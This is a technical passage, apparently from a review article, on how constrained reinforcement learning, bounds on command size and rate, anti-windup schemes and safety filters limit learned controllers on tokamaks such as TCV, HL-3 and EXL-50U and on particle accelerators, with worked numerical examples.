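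The multiplier is used only during training, but the control system must compute the remaining budget during operation. The constraint cost must therefore be something that sensors can measure in time, such as the beam loss measured by a beam-loss monitor.

Sootla and colleagues also started training with a strict budget and loosened it towards its final value, because strict budgets had led to smaller bursts of cost. They still consider it almost impossible to avoid all violations when the algorithm has no model of its environment.

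### What an average can hide

If a budget allows an average of one violation per shot, a policy that commits one violation in every shot meets it exactly. So does a policy that commits no violations in nine shots and ten in the tenth.

| Measure | One violation in every shot | Nine clean shots, one with ten |
|---|---|---|
| Average per shot | 1 | 1 |
| Shots with more than one violation | 0% | 10% |
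| Average over the worst 20% of shots | 1 | 5 |
| Average over the worst 10% of shots | 1 | 10 |

A chance constraint that lets at most 5% of shots exceed one violation rules out the uneven policy in the second row. But it counts a shot with a thousand violations the same as one with two. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst fraction of outcomes, accounts for how bad those outcomes are, and *TRC* describes a version of CPO built on it.

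Another way to limit the tail is to use the mean and the variance. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) takes its name from Cantelli's inequality, under which a quantity with variance σ² has a probability of at most σ²/(σ² + a²) of lying at least a above its mean. For the uneven policy, σ² is 9 and a is 9, so the bound is 10%. This is exactly the share of bad shots, so no policy with the same mean and variance could have a larger share of shots this far above the mean.

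The strictest version requires every shot to stay within the budget. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) contrasts limits on expected cost with state-wise safety, which requires every state to satisfy the constraint. In theory, an average budget of zero is equivalent to state-wise safety, because costs cannot be negative. In training, however, a zero budget means that λ can only rise, and rare violations have little effect on it. If one shot in 10,000 breaks the limit, a batch of 1,000 shots contains no violation about 90% of the time, and λ does not change.

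### Which limits suit a budget

A budget suits harm that adds up gradually. The activation of a cyclotron's parts grows with the total beam lost, so a smaller loss one day can offset a slightly larger loss the day before. Stooke and colleagues give wear and tear on a robot as an example. A budget also suits trips whose only consequence is lost beam time, provided that the protection system works every time.

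A budget does not suit a limit where one event can break the machine. If a single overcurrent can deform a coil, even one per shot is too many. Such a limit needs a check on every command, for example by a safety filter, and an independent interlock as backup. A designer can still budget how often the current exceeds 80% of its rating, and leave the limit itself to the filter and interlock.

### Planned ramp-downs on TCV

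Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, used a form of chance constraint to plan how a shot should end. Their policy takes only time as input, so it is not a feedback controller. Before the shot, it produces a schedule that the group programmed into TCV by hand for the existing controllers to follow.

A ramp-down lowers the plasma current and stored energy so that losing the plasma afterwards does little harm, but it also pushes the plasma towards several stability limits. One is the density limit, which falls as the plasma current falls. Operators track it with the Greenwald fraction, the ratio of the density to this limit. If the current drops faster than the density, the fraction rises, and near 1 a disruption becomes likely. At JET, a large tokamak in England, raising the current from 3 to 3.5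 million amperes increased the share of shots that disrupted from about 20% to about 50%, and most disruptions happened during termination.

Existing simulators model ramp-downs poorly, so the group learned a model from data. It has two balance equations, one for stored energy and one for the number of particles, and uses neural networks for the terms that are hard to predict from physics. The group trained it on 311 past ramp-downs, tested it on 131 others, then refined its confinement terms on 44 shots at or below 200 kA. Only five shots came from the high-performance regime of interest. Errors were within tens of percent for most test shots, but could be much larger for the worst 5%. The model simulates about 10,000 ramp-downs per second on one graphics processor.

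Reinforcement learning then chose schedules for the plasma current, elongation, minor radius (half the plasma's width) and heating by neutral beams. Each simulated ramp-down started from different conditions and met different disturbances, such as weaker confinement or an error in the gap to the inner wall. The group took some of these ranges from data and picked others ad hoc. The reward fell with elapsed time, current and energy until the plasma reached 40 kA and 0.5 kJ. It also contained these penalties:

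| Limit | Soft, penalty 1,000 | Hard, penalty 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Greenwald fraction | above 0.8 | above 1.0 |
| Safety factor near the edge | below about 3.2 | below 2.0 |
| Poloidal beta (plasma pressure relative to the field from the plasma current) | above 1.75 | none |
| Growth rate of the vertical instability | above 750 per second | none |

Each penalty applied only when the probability of breaking the limit exceeded 5%, because requiring every simulated case to stay within the limit would have made the ramp-downs slow and overcautious. The penalty weights were fixed, with no multiplier to adjust them. None of the limits applied to a coil. An evolution strategy, which tries many slightly altered policies and moves towards the better ones, worked better than PPO here.

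The original ramp-down had disrupted twice, at about 80 kA and 4 kJ. The experiment with optimised schedules took nine shots. The first reached its goal before disrupting, but it followed the planned shape badly because of an old software error, which the group used two more shots to fix. The next shot ended in a vertical displacement after a small error in the inner gap raised the instability's growth rate about tenfold. The group added such gap errors to the training, and a later shot with similar errors stayed stable. The last five shots all ended at low current and energy. In one, a software fault caused a current spike at the end, and the group counted the lowest current before the spike as the end point.

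Wang and colleagues compared the results with those of the five earlier high-performance shots using the Mann–Whitney U test, which ranks all the outcomes together and checks whether one group tends to rank lower.

| Optimised shots included | p-value, current at termination | p-value, energy at termination |
|---|---|---|
| Without the two debugging shots | 0.024 | 0.0025 |
| All | 0.12 | 0.0020 |

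The improvement in stored energy holds with or without two of the shots, but the improvement in current depends on leaving them out. Wang and colleagues urge caution because the samples are small and a tokamak's condition drifts. The schedules also changed several times during the experiment, so the test compares a whole development process with older shots and cannot isolate the effect of the chance constraint. They add that the schedules were fairly simple, and that a human expert with the same fast model might have found similar ones.

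The last test raised the starting current by about 20%, from 140 to 170 kA, where the database held no high-performance ramp-downs. The model's forecasts were made before the shots, with no published adjustment in between, and both attempts ended successfully. In one, the measurements mostly fell within the predicted range. In the other, the machine lost neutral beam power and the plasma began with a tearing mode, an instability that breaks up the magnetic surfaces. The model included neither problem, and the plasma strayed further from the forecast but did not disrupt. Two successes are encouraging, but they are statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%.

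### Constrained training on real machines

None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments below ran a formal constrained reinforcement learning method (a multiplier update, CPO or state augmentation) on a tokamak or accelerator. Anzalone lists the absence of such methods in accelerator control as a key open problem.

| Work | Treatment of limits | On hardware? |
|---|---|---|
| Haj Tahar and colleagues | Fixed penalties for beam loss and interlock events | Yes, PSI Injector 2 |
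| *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* | PPO on the reward alone | Yes, EXL-50U |
| Wang and colleagues | Fixed penalties above a 5% violation probability | Yes, as schedules on TCV |
| Colen and colleagues | Fixed-weight penalty on predicted energy | No, simulated CEBAF |
| *From Uncertain to Safe* | Bound on the safety factor, with a generative model | No, benchmark task |

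In *Explainable physics-based constraints on reinforcement learning for accelerator controls*, Colen, Schram and colleagues (2025) came close to using an explicit constraint budget on a simulation of CEBAF, an electron accelerator in Virginia. Their policy sets the accelerating fields in 197 cavities to keep the total energy gain within 2 MeV of 1,050 MeV. A second model learns to predict the energy, and training penalizes the policy when the prediction leaves this band. With a neural network as the energy model, the policy reached the band in all eight runs for each objective, while a standard algorithm with the energy penalty in its reward did so in at most half. But the weight on the constraint is fixed, so training doesn't steer the policy towards a stated budget. Arc faults, which shut off the beam, are handled in the reward, although they would suit a budget of so many per hour.

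*From Uncertain to Safe* (2025) requires the edge safety factor to stay above a bound at all times. It uses a diffusion model, which generates whole control sequences by gradually removing noise. About 71% of the training samples were unsafe. Among the methods that met the bound, this one tracked the targets best, but that result comes only from the benchmark.

The reward in the cyclotron experiments at PSI includes a strong penalty for beam-loss events and a separate term, −½ tanh(ΔI/30), where ΔI is the measured loss signal's excess over its reference value. Because tanh flattens out, the first 30 units of excess lower the reward by about 0.38, and the next 60 together by only 0.12. Activation does not level off in this way, and a budget on total lost beam would count the ninetieth unit as much as the first.

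## Bounds on the size and speed of commands

Penalties and budgets shape a policy during training but don't check its commands once it runs on the machine. The simplest check at that stage is a fixed bound on the size of each command and on how much it can differ from the previous one. The table shows four ways to impose such bounds, with invented numbers for a coil whose power supply delivers up to 500 volts in either direction.

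| Mechanism | Input | Operation | Output | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amplitude clipping | Requested voltage | Take the nearest value in the permitted range | A voltage within the range | 650 V becomes 500 V |
| Rate limit | Requested voltage and the last voltage sent | Move from the last voltage towards the request, by a fixed step at most | A voltage close to the last one | With a 20 V step, a request to go from 100 to 400 V gives 120 V |
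| Bounded output layer | The raw number from the network's last layer | Squash it to between −1 and 1, for instance with tanh, then scale it to the supply's range | A voltage within the range | 1.5 becomes 0.905, then 453 V |
| Restricted action range | The same squashed number | Scale it to a range narrower than the supply's | A voltage well inside the range | With ±300 V, 0.905 becomes 272 V |

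In symbols, clipping sends

sat(u) = max(u_min, min(u_max, u))

and a rate limit applies the same function to the change in the command. Both take a few comparisons per coil and need no model of the plasma.

Two policies on EXL-50U, a spherical tokamak in China, use bounded outputs. Each output a lies between −1 and 1, and the software converts it to a voltage:

V = V_min + ½(1 + a)(V_max − V_min)

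The policy in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* can command voltages within ±180 V. The simulated power supply clips at 190 V, so it never clips the policy's commands.

The policy in *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* has six outputs, one for the central solenoid and one for each of five pairs of coils. The upper and lower coils of a pair always receive the same voltage. This also restricts the policy, because by symmetry equal voltages produce almost no vertical force on a plasma at the midplane. A conventional controller handles the vertical position with separate coils, because the network runs too slowly to do so.

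The voltage a power supply delivers can differ from the command, so a limit on the command does not limit the voltage exactly. The EXL-50U simulator mimics the real supplies by multiplying each command by a constant and adding an offset. If the constant were 1.05 and the offset 5 V, a command of 500 V would produce 530 V. The policies that Subbotin and colleagues tested on DIII-D send a number between −10 and +10, which sets the share of the supply voltage that a chopper passes on. Schuster, Walker and colleagues (2005) point out in *Plasma vertical stabilization with actuation constraints in the DIII-D tokamak* that the highest voltage a chopper can deliver depends on the coil's current and on the supply, so a fixed limit of ±10 on the command gives a voltage limit that varies.

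### The two limits on HL-3

On HL-3, Wu and colleagues clip changes in the 17 coil voltages to 20 V per millisecond. At that rate, a supply would need 50 ms to go from −500 V to +500 V.

The policy's 14 inputs are the plasma current, six measures of the plasma's shape and position, and a target for each of these seven. The inputs don't include the coil currents or the previous voltages, and the network has no memory, so it has no information about how far the next command can move under the rate limit. Training could partly make up for this, because every simulated run began from the same moment of the same reference shot, but real shots start differently.

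Other designs give the policy more information. On TCV, the policy of Tracey and colleagues receives the currents of all 19 coils it commands. *Praxist* (2026) describes a simulated control task for a machine like MAST-U, a British spherical tokamak, where the inputs in most scenarios include 12 coil currents and the previous 12 voltage commands. In this task, separate channels for vertical position, radial position and shape act on the same coils. The software adds their voltages before applying a single clip and rate limit, because the sum of three commands can exceed the bounds even when each command is within them.

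HL-3's other limit lets each coil current cross zero only once, and no bound on voltage can express it. If a coil with an inductance of 10 millihenries has a steady −10 V across it, its current falls by 1 A per millisecond. At this small voltage, a current that starts at 300 A stays positive over 200 ms, while one that starts at 100 A reverses halfway through. The reversal is allowed only if the current has not crossed zero before, which cannot be determined from the voltage alone.

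Wu and colleagues therefore compute their penalty of 1 per coil from the currents that their learned model of the machine predicts. If the penalty repeats at every later step, as the formula suggests, then with their discount factor of 0.98 one coil can lower the total discounted reward by up to 50. But after a coil's second crossing, a third would add no further penalty. The policy also has to avoid the crossings without observing the currents. A check on the machine would need to record each coil's past crossings and predict its next current, which is a simple form of the model-based correction described in the next section.

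### Why a voltage bound does not limit the current

The same 10 mH coil shows how far apart the two limits are. If resistance is neglected, the current changes at a rate of

dI/dt = V / L

which at 500 V is 50,000 A per second, or 50 A per millisecond. Suppose the coil's current limit is 5 kA. A policy that holds 500 V takes the current from zero to the limit in 100 ms, and a clip at 500 V passes every command on the way. At 4.8 kA, 4 ms remain.

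Resistance would eventually stop the rise in current, but with 20 milliohms the current would settle at 500 / 0.02 = 25 kA, far above the 5 kA limit. Keeping it below 5 kA by bounding the voltage alone would require a bound of 100 V, which would cut the coil's speed to a fifth. For a superconducting coil, no useful voltage bound would keep the current within the limit, as the overcurrent shutdowns on EAST illustrate.

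A designer can avoid the problem by having the policy command currents and a conventional control loop set the voltages. A bound on the command then limits the loop's target current, though the actual current may overshoot it.

If the policy commands voltages, something has to cut the voltage before the current reaches its limit. How long before depends on every delay between the measurement and the coil. If the supply responds 0.5 ms late, the current rises by another 25 A. A controller that checks the current once per millisecond may notice a crossing up to 1 ms late, which adds 50 A. If the voltage can then drop to zero at once, the controller must cut it at

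I_cut = I_max − (V/L)(t_cycle + t_delay) = 5,000 − 50 × 1.5 = 4,925 A

A rate limit makes the required margin much larger. With HL-3's limit of 20 V per millisecond applied to this coil, the voltage takes 25 ms to fall from 500 V to zero. Its average over that time is 250 V, so the current keeps rising by

V² / (2Ls) = 500² / (2 × 0.01 × 20,000) = 625 A

where s is the rate limit in volts per second.

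| Source of margin | Extra current |
|---|---|
| Supply delay of 0.5 ms | 25 A |
| Control cycle of 1 ms | 50 A |
| Rate limit of 20 V per ms | 625 A |
| Total | 700 A |

The controller now has to start reducing the voltage at 4.3 kA. If it starts at 4.8 kA, the current peaks at 5.5 kA, 10% over the limit, whatever the controller does next. A rate limit that reduces stress on the supply can therefore endanger the coil. If the supply can handle it, the designer can exempt voltage reductions towards zero from the rate limit. Narrowing the voltage range also helps, because the rate-limit term grows with the square of the voltage and is 156 A at 250 V.

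The real margin would have to be larger still, because the plasma, the vessel and neighbouring coils also induce voltages in each coil. The circuit equations for EXL-50U include these voltages, which can add to the supply voltage.

### When the simulator leaves out the bound

A policy trained without one of the machine's bounds can learn to rely on commands that the machine cannot carry out. Suppose it has learned to stop a drift with a pulse of 200 V lasting 2 ms. If the machine limits voltage changes to 20 V per millisecond, the coil receives 20 V, 40 V and then 20 V in successive milliseconds as the voltage rises and returns to zero. The coil receives only a fifth of the intended volt-seconds, and some of them arrive after the pulse should have ended.

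The remedy is to include the bounds in the simulator. The vertical policy on EXL-50U trained with the same voltage limits as the conventional controllers it was compared with. For DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues included a model of the choppers, which computes the average voltage from the command, the coil current and the supply voltage. DIII-D's wiring also links groups of coils, so that some must carry the excess current of others. Because this wiring can change from shot to shot, each policy worked with only one arrangement. On HL-3, Wu and colleagues describe the rate limit as part of the learning problem, which suggests that their policy trained with it.

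### Integrators that wind up

Most conventional controllers on tokamaks are PID controllers, which compute a command from the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change. The accumulated sum can keep growing after the power supply reaches its voltage limit, a problem called wind-up. Suppose a 1 cm error adds 10 V per millisecond to this part of the command, and the supply is limited to 180 V. After 40 ms, the command reaches 400 V. If the plasma then overshoots to 1 cm on the other side, the sum takes 22 ms to fall back to 180 V, and in the meantime the supply pushes the plasma the wrong way at full voltage.

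A network without memory cannot wind up, but adding an integral of the error makes windup possible. The vertical policy on EXL-50U tended to leave a small steady error, so the group tested adding such an integral. On a simulated shot that the policy had not trained on, this cut the time-weighted tracking error from 14.1 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ m·s² but raised the root-mean-square voltage from 24 to 30 V. The group left the treatment of saturation to later work.

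EXL-50U's own PID controller is less prone to wind-up because, in each cycle, it adds a change to its previous command and clips the result. As long as it stores the clipped value, the command cannot accumulate past the limit. An integral added outside the policy can wind up unless it stops accumulating while the supply is at its limit.

*Optimal PID and Antiwindup Control Design as a Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2020) uses reinforcement learning to tune a PID controller and its protection against wind-up together. It builds the clip from max(0, x), a standard neural network component, so the clip can be part of the model during training.

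### Losing an unstable plasma

A saturated supply is most dangerous when the plasma is unstable. Let x be the plasma's vertical drift, γ its growth rate and b the strength with which a voltage u pushes back. Then

dx/dt = γx − bu

If the voltage cannot exceed U, the controller can bring the plasma back only while x is smaller than bU/γ. Beyond that, the drift grows faster than full voltage can reduce it, so no controller can recover the plasma. Schuster and colleagues derive the same boundary for DIII-D's six vertical coils and call the region inside it the controllable region.

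Delays and rate limits shrink the region from which the controller can recover. A delay t multiplies the region's size by e^(−γt), where γ is the growth rate of the drift, because the drift grows unopposed during the delay. If the voltage takes a time T to ramp from zero to its maximum, the factor is (1 − e^(−γT))/(γT). The table assumes that full voltage, applied at once, can recover a 5 cm drift at a growth rate of 150 per second, and that the push is equally strong at 1,400 per second. These are roughly the growth rates on TCV at low and high elongation. The supply has a range of ±180 V, so at 20 V per millisecond the ramp takes 9 ms.

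| How the voltage arrives | Largest recoverable drift at 150 per second | At 1,400 per second |
|---|---|---|
| Full voltage at once | 5 cm | 5.4 mm |
| Full voltage after 0.5 ms | 4.6 cm | 2.7 mm |
| Ramp of 20 V per ms | 2.7 cm | 0.4 mm |

With the slower instability, the rate limit removes about half of the region. With the faster one, it leaves less than half a millimetre, which measurement noise alone could exceed. This kind of rate limit is therefore unsuitable for the coils that stabilise a very elongated plasma.

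Current limits are less urgent than voltage limits. *Improving tokamak vertical position control*, a simulation study of the ITER and JET tokamaks, describes current saturation as relatively benign. A coil's current builds up gradually, which leaves time to plan, and the controller loses only one degree of freedom when a coil reaches its limit. Voltage saturation happens without this warning, because the controller's own command causes it.

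Schuster and colleagues designed a correction for voltage limits in vertical control on DIII-D. It leaves the existing controller alone while the supplies are within their limits and the plasma is well inside the controllable region. Near the edge of that region, it takes over and applies full voltage in the direction that brings the plasma back. A separate rate limiter stops the shape controller from requesting coil currents that change faster than the voltage allows. A watchdog restricts the voltages on the shaping coils, which also push on the plasma and can suddenly shrink the controllable region. A learned policy that commands the shaping coils while a conventional loop handles vertical control could shrink it in the same way.

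In simulations where the requested currents jumped by about 280 A, the correction made the response smoother, and the rate limiter considerably shortened the settling time of some coils. The scheme relies on an estimate of the unstable motion, which no sensor measures directly, and it can fail if the estimate is bad. *Toward the Implementation of an Anti-Windup Scheme for Vertical and Shape Control*, by Schuster, Walker and colleagues, extends the approach to the shape loop.

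### Measurements of saturation

The tokamak experiments with learned policies give little direct evidence of how often commands reach a bound. Wu and colleagues report how closely the plasma followed its targets in six shots, but not how many of the 17 commands per millisecond were clipped.

The closest measurement comes from the vertical policy on EXL-50U. In all seven shots compared, the rms voltage was lower during 100 ms under the learned policy than during the preceding 100 ms of conventional control. Both controllers typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 mm. In simulations of four shots, the policy with the added integral had an rms voltage between 12 and 33 V, against a limit of 190 V.

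The supplies could still have saturated despite these low figures. A supply that spends 2% of its time at 190 V and the rest at zero has an rms voltage of 27 V, in the middle of that range. Saturation tends to come in short bursts when the plasma is drifting fastest, so an average over 100 ms can hide it. The share of cycles in which each coil's command reached its amplitude or rate limit would be more informative, and the control software could count those cycles with almost no extra computation.

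A bound on voltage does not by itself keep coil currents at their planned levels. During its longest shot, the second EXL-50U policy kept its voltages within the range of its output layer, but it drove the currents in one pair of coils above the levels planned for conventional control and those in two other pairs close to zero. The group notes that the policy has no hard guarantees on coil currents and voltages or on the plasma's limits, and that the machine needs a fallback PID controller and an interlock.

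## Safety filters that correct a command before it is sent

A safety filter checks whether a command's predicted result stays within the operating envelope, whereas clipping only checks the command against fixed numbers. In each control cycle, the policy proposes a command and a model predicts the resulting state. If that state is inside the envelope, the filter sends the command to the machine unchanged. Otherwise, it sends the nearest command that keeps the machine inside.

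The filter does not have to control the machine well. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) compares it to an assistance system that overrules a student driver only when necessary, and argues that such a component is generally easier to design than a good policy. Engineers can also retrain the policy without rebuilding the filter. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) states that model-free reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error without a model of the machine, has no safety guarantee of its own. Any proof that such a policy is safe has to come from an added component.

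### Projection onto the permitted commands

The simplest filter looks one step ahead. It solves a quadratic program, a problem with a squared distance to minimise and linear limits to respect:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to c + g·u ≤ C

Here u is the vector of commands, c is the present value of the limited quantity, C is its limit, and g is the amount by which each command raises that quantity.

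Suppose two coils share a supply that can deliver 400 V in total, and the policy requests 300 V and 200 V. Clipping each coil at 500 V would leave both requests unchanged, even though together they exceed the supply's limit. The filter lowers both voltages equally to reach the nearest permitted pair, 250 V and 150 V. Cutting only the first coil to 200 V would also meet the limit, but it would move the command a Euclidean distance of 100 V instead of 71 V.

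Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, turned this projection into a last layer for the policy network. A second network learns g from recorded transitions, and the correction then has a closed form:

λ = max(0, (g·u_policy + c − C) / (g·g)), u = u_policy − λg

In the example, g is (1, 1), c is 0 and λ is 100/2 = 50. The formula takes three lines of code, but it holds only if at most one limit is active. If the first coil also has a limit of 220 V, the two limits give λ = 80 and λ = 50. The method applies only the larger correction, which yields 220 V and 200 V, and their sum of 420 V still exceeds the shared limit of 400 V. A full solver would return 220 V and 180 V, which meets both limits.

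Dalal and colleagues tested the layer in simulations where an object had to stay away from walls and was usually close to only one at a time. They pretrained the model on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task and report no violations during the policy's training. Several coils of a tokamak can approach their limits together, so a designer would need the full solver or would have to try every combination of active limits. With an upper and a lower current limit on each of TCV's 19 coils, there are 703 pairs of limits and 8,436 triples.

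### The barrier condition

A one-step projection may let the machine run at full speed until the last cycle before a limit. A control barrier function slows the approach. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the envelope, zero at its edge and negative outside. Agrawal and Sreenath (2017), in *Discrete Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control of Discrete Systems*, extended the method from continuous time to controllers that act in steps, with the navigation of two-legged robots as their application. In its linear form, the condition on each command is

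h(next) ≥ (1 − κ)·h(now), with 0 < κ ≤ 1

If every command meets the condition, h after n steps is at least (1 − κ)ⁿ times its starting value. So if the model is exact, a machine that starts inside the envelope never leaves it.

For a coil current, h can be the headroom, the distance to the current limit. With 200 A of headroom and κ = 0.1, at least 180 A must remain after the next step, so the current may rise by at most 20 A. If the current always rises by the maximum, the next two steps allow 18 A and 16.2 A, and about 70 A of headroom remains after ten steps. For the 10 mH coil of the previous section and a cycle of 1 ms, a rise of 20 A needs 200 V, so the filter caps the voltage at 200 V, then 180 V, then 162 V. With κ = 1, the condition only forbids crossing the limit.

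Since κ applies per step, its value depends on the control rate. At 4 kHz, 0.1 per millisecond is equivalent to about 0.026 per step.

Finding a valid h is the hard part. At every state with h ≥ 0, some available command must satisfy the condition. A set of states with this property is called control invariant. Headroom alone is not a valid h if the supply cannot cut its voltage quickly enough. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for linear models with convex limits. The method computes a control invariant set, then defines h as one minus the factor by which the set must be scaled for its edge to pass through the current state. A state halfway to the edge has h = 0.5, and a state outside the set has a negative h. If the set includes some extra margin, the filter also brings the machine back after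 it has left the set.

### Filters that keep a backup plan

The predictive filter of Wabersich and Zeilinger replaces the barrier with a plan. It needs a terminal set, a region in which a known controller can hold the machine indefinitely. Each cycle runs as follows:

1. The filter searches for a sequence of N commands whose first member is as close as possible to the policy's command. Every predicted state must respect the limits, and the last must lie in the terminal set.
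2. If such a sequence exists, the filter sends its first command.
3. If none exists, the filter falls back on the last successful plan and solves the same problem over the steps that remain of it.
4. If the plan runs out before a new one is found, the machine is in the terminal set and the known controller takes over.

The guarantee holds because the filter sends a command only when it has a safe way to continue afterwards. When the model is uncertain, the filter surrounds the predicted states with a tube that widens with time and tightens the limits to match, so the whole run stays safe with a chosen probability. The filter was tested on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up without overshooting, with little initial data away from its resting position.

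For a tokamak, a small, round plasma with low coil currents would be a natural terminal set, because a round plasma has no vertical instability. But the plasma may take a long time to reach this state. If the transition takes 200 ms, a filter that plans all of it in 1 ms steps for 17 coils must compute 3,400 voltages in every 1 ms cycle.

### Shields built from a written rule

Some rules concern the order of events, such as HL-3's rule that each coil current may cross zero only once. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues write such rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements like "whenever a valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". They combine the rule with a coarse, finite-state model of the machine. An algorithm then solves the combination as a game against the machine's surroundings, finding the states from which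 the controller can obey the rule forever, whatever the surroundings do. A filter called a shield permits only the actions that keep the machine in those states. It can give the policy a list of safe actions before each choice, or correct an unsafe choice afterwards.

On HL-3, the coarse model could record each coil's voltage, the 25 A band in which its current lies, and whether that current has already crossed zero. Suppose a coil has made its one allowed crossing and has −100 V across it. If the voltage can return to zero by only 20 V per millisecond, the current in a 10 mH coil falls by another 25 A before the voltage reaches zero. To avoid a second crossing, the shield must therefore start the return while at least 25 A remain. The game solver computes this threshold, so it does not have to be specified in advance.

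The drawback is the number of possible actions, since even with only three voltage levels per coil, HL-3's 17 coils have about 129 million joint commands. A separate shield for each coil avoids this but ignores the voltages that coils induce in each other. The coarse model must also include everything the real machine can do, so the shield usually forbids some safe commands.

### What the guarantees assume

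The proofs hold under conditions that a real machine may not meet. The table applies the barrier condition to the 10 mH coil, with a supply of ±500 V, a cycle of 1 ms and a policy that always pushes towards the limit.

| κ | Headroom at which the filter first intervenes | Largest voltage cut from one cycle to the next | Overshoot if the current rises 5 A per cycle more than predicted | Overshoot if readings are one cycle old |
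|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 1,250 A | 20 V | 125 A | none |
| 0.1 | 500 A | 50 V | 50 A | none |
| 0.25 | 200 A | 125 V | 20 A | none |
| 1 | 50 A | 500 V | 5 A | 50 A |

If the filter's model omits a 50 V disturbance, for instance from a neighbouring coil, the current rises 5 A more per cycle than predicted. It then settles 5/κ amperes beyond the limit, where the correction cancels the error, so a gentler filter, with a smaller κ, overshoots more. Designers can prevent this by requiring 5 A more headroom in each prediction, if they know that 5 A is the worst case.

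Minor deviations from the model can also make the predictive filter fail. To address this, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, added a second optimisation problem with softened limits, which always has a solution and steers the machine back within its limits. They showed this in numerical examples.

A learned model's error bound may be wrong too. Schoellig and colleagues warn that a Bayesian model becomes overconfident when its assumed structure does not fit the machine. A model may also omit some quantities. The linear model behind the policy in *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* describes the plasma's current and position but not its shape, so a filter built on it could not protect the X-point.

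A filter with κ = 1 that works from readings one cycle old may compute 50 A of headroom when none is left, and so let the coil current rise 50 A over its limit in one cycle. With κ at or below 0.25, the current approaches the limit slowly enough that one cycle of delay does not push it over. Longer delays require a smaller κ, or a model that predicts the present state from commands that have been sent but have not yet taken effect.

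A safety proof that allows for disturbances holds only up to a stated disturbance size, and a larger bound leaves less operating space. If a disturbance can raise the current by 40 A in any cycle, the filter must be ready to apply −400 V at the limit. If disturbances can keep adding 60 A per cycle, no margin is large enough, because the coil's full −500 V removes only 50 A per cycle.

A small bound on the probability of failure per cycle can still allow frequent failures. At 10,000 cycles per second, a failure probability of one in 10,000 per cycle gives a 63% chance of at least one failure each second, if the failures are independent. The 2018 predictive filter avoids this problem because it defines safety with a probability that covers all cycles together.

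The filter works only if at least one permitted command exists in every cycle. If the supply may change by only 20 V per millisecond, as on HL-3, the limits in the third column of the table exclude every κ above 0.04, and the filter has to begin slowing the current 1,250 A before the limit, although the best possible braking needs only 625 A. A better barrier would include the present voltage, for example h = I_max − I − V²/(2Ls) for positive V, where s is the rate limit.

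Even when a permitted command exists, the computer may not find it in time. Agrawal and Sreenath showed that the barrier condition in discrete time generally leads to a nonlinear program, which is harder to solve than a quadratic one. *Barrier Function Overrides For Non-Convex Fixed Wing Flight Control and Self-Driving Cars* (2025) adds that the problem can become non-convex, with permitted commands in separate regions, even for linear dynamics. For example, a rule to keep power supplies from sticking might forbid any coil current from ending a cycle within 20 A of zero. The permitted voltages for a coil near zero would then form two separate intervals, and 19 such coils would give up to 524,288 combinations of intervals to compare. A simple upper limit on current does not cause this problem, because the next current depends linearly on the voltage.

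### Protecting a coil and losing the plasma

A barrier limits one quantity, and other variables in the machine may grow without bound while that quantity stays within its limit. *When are safety filters safe?* (Choi, Tomlin and colleagues, 2025) analyses the behaviour of these other variables, called the internal dynamics, and defines minimum-phase conditions, which require that they can settle while the barrier condition holds. For a linear system with a single command, the conditions reduce to a test of whether the internal dynamics are stable without any control. The paper does not study tokamaks, but an elongated plasma fails this test because its vertical position is unstable.

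Take a plasma with a vertical growth rate γ of 150 per second, roughly TCV's estimate at low elongation, and a single coil that holds it in place. If the plasma's mass is neglected, its drift z follows

dz/dt = γ(z − aI)

where aI is the drift that the coil current I can just hold. Let a be 1 cm per kA, the current limit 5 kA and the fastest rise 50 A per millisecond. Suppose a disturbance pushes the plasma to 4.9 cm while the current is 4.8 kA. The coil can still save it.

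| Control near the limit | Highest current | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Full voltage, no filter | 4.95 kA | The drift reverses within 3 ms |
| Filter with κ = 0.25 | 4.94 kA | The drift reverses within 4 ms |
| Filter with κ = 0.1 | below 5 kA | The drift passes 5 cm after about 8 ms, and the plasma is lost |

The cautious filter loses a plasma that an unfiltered controller would have saved without exceeding the coil's limit. It slows the rise in current just when a fast rise is needed to save the plasma, and its barrier has no term for the drift.

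At a drift of 5.2 cm, the two goals conflict. If the filter holds the current at 5 kA, the drift doubles to more than 10 cm in about 22 ms. If the controller may raise the current to 5.5 kA, the drift falls back below 5 cm after about 14 ms, but the coil spends about 24 ms above its limit. Whether that is acceptable depends on the reason for the limit. A copper coil that overheats over seconds could probably tolerate it, but a superconducting coil close to a quench could not. On EAST, the protection system stops the shot when a coil passes 12.5 kA, so exceeding that limit would lose the plasma anyway.

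Published filter designs often put the coil's limits ahead of plasma stability. Choi and colleagues describe a common quadratic program with one constraint for safety and another for stability. When no command satisfies both, designers often relax the stability constraint. This priority could be wrong in a large tokamak, where a disruption may do more damage than a brief overcurrent.

Separate coils for vertical control reduce the conflict between limiting coils and keeping the plasma stable, but do not remove it. The poloidal field coils together control the plasma's shape, position and stability, so when a filter limits one coil, the others compensate, which can change the plasma's stability. A learned policy can cause the same problem without a filter. The EXL-50U group warns that the uneven coil currents its policy produced may reduce the vertical stability margin in high-performance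 plasmas.

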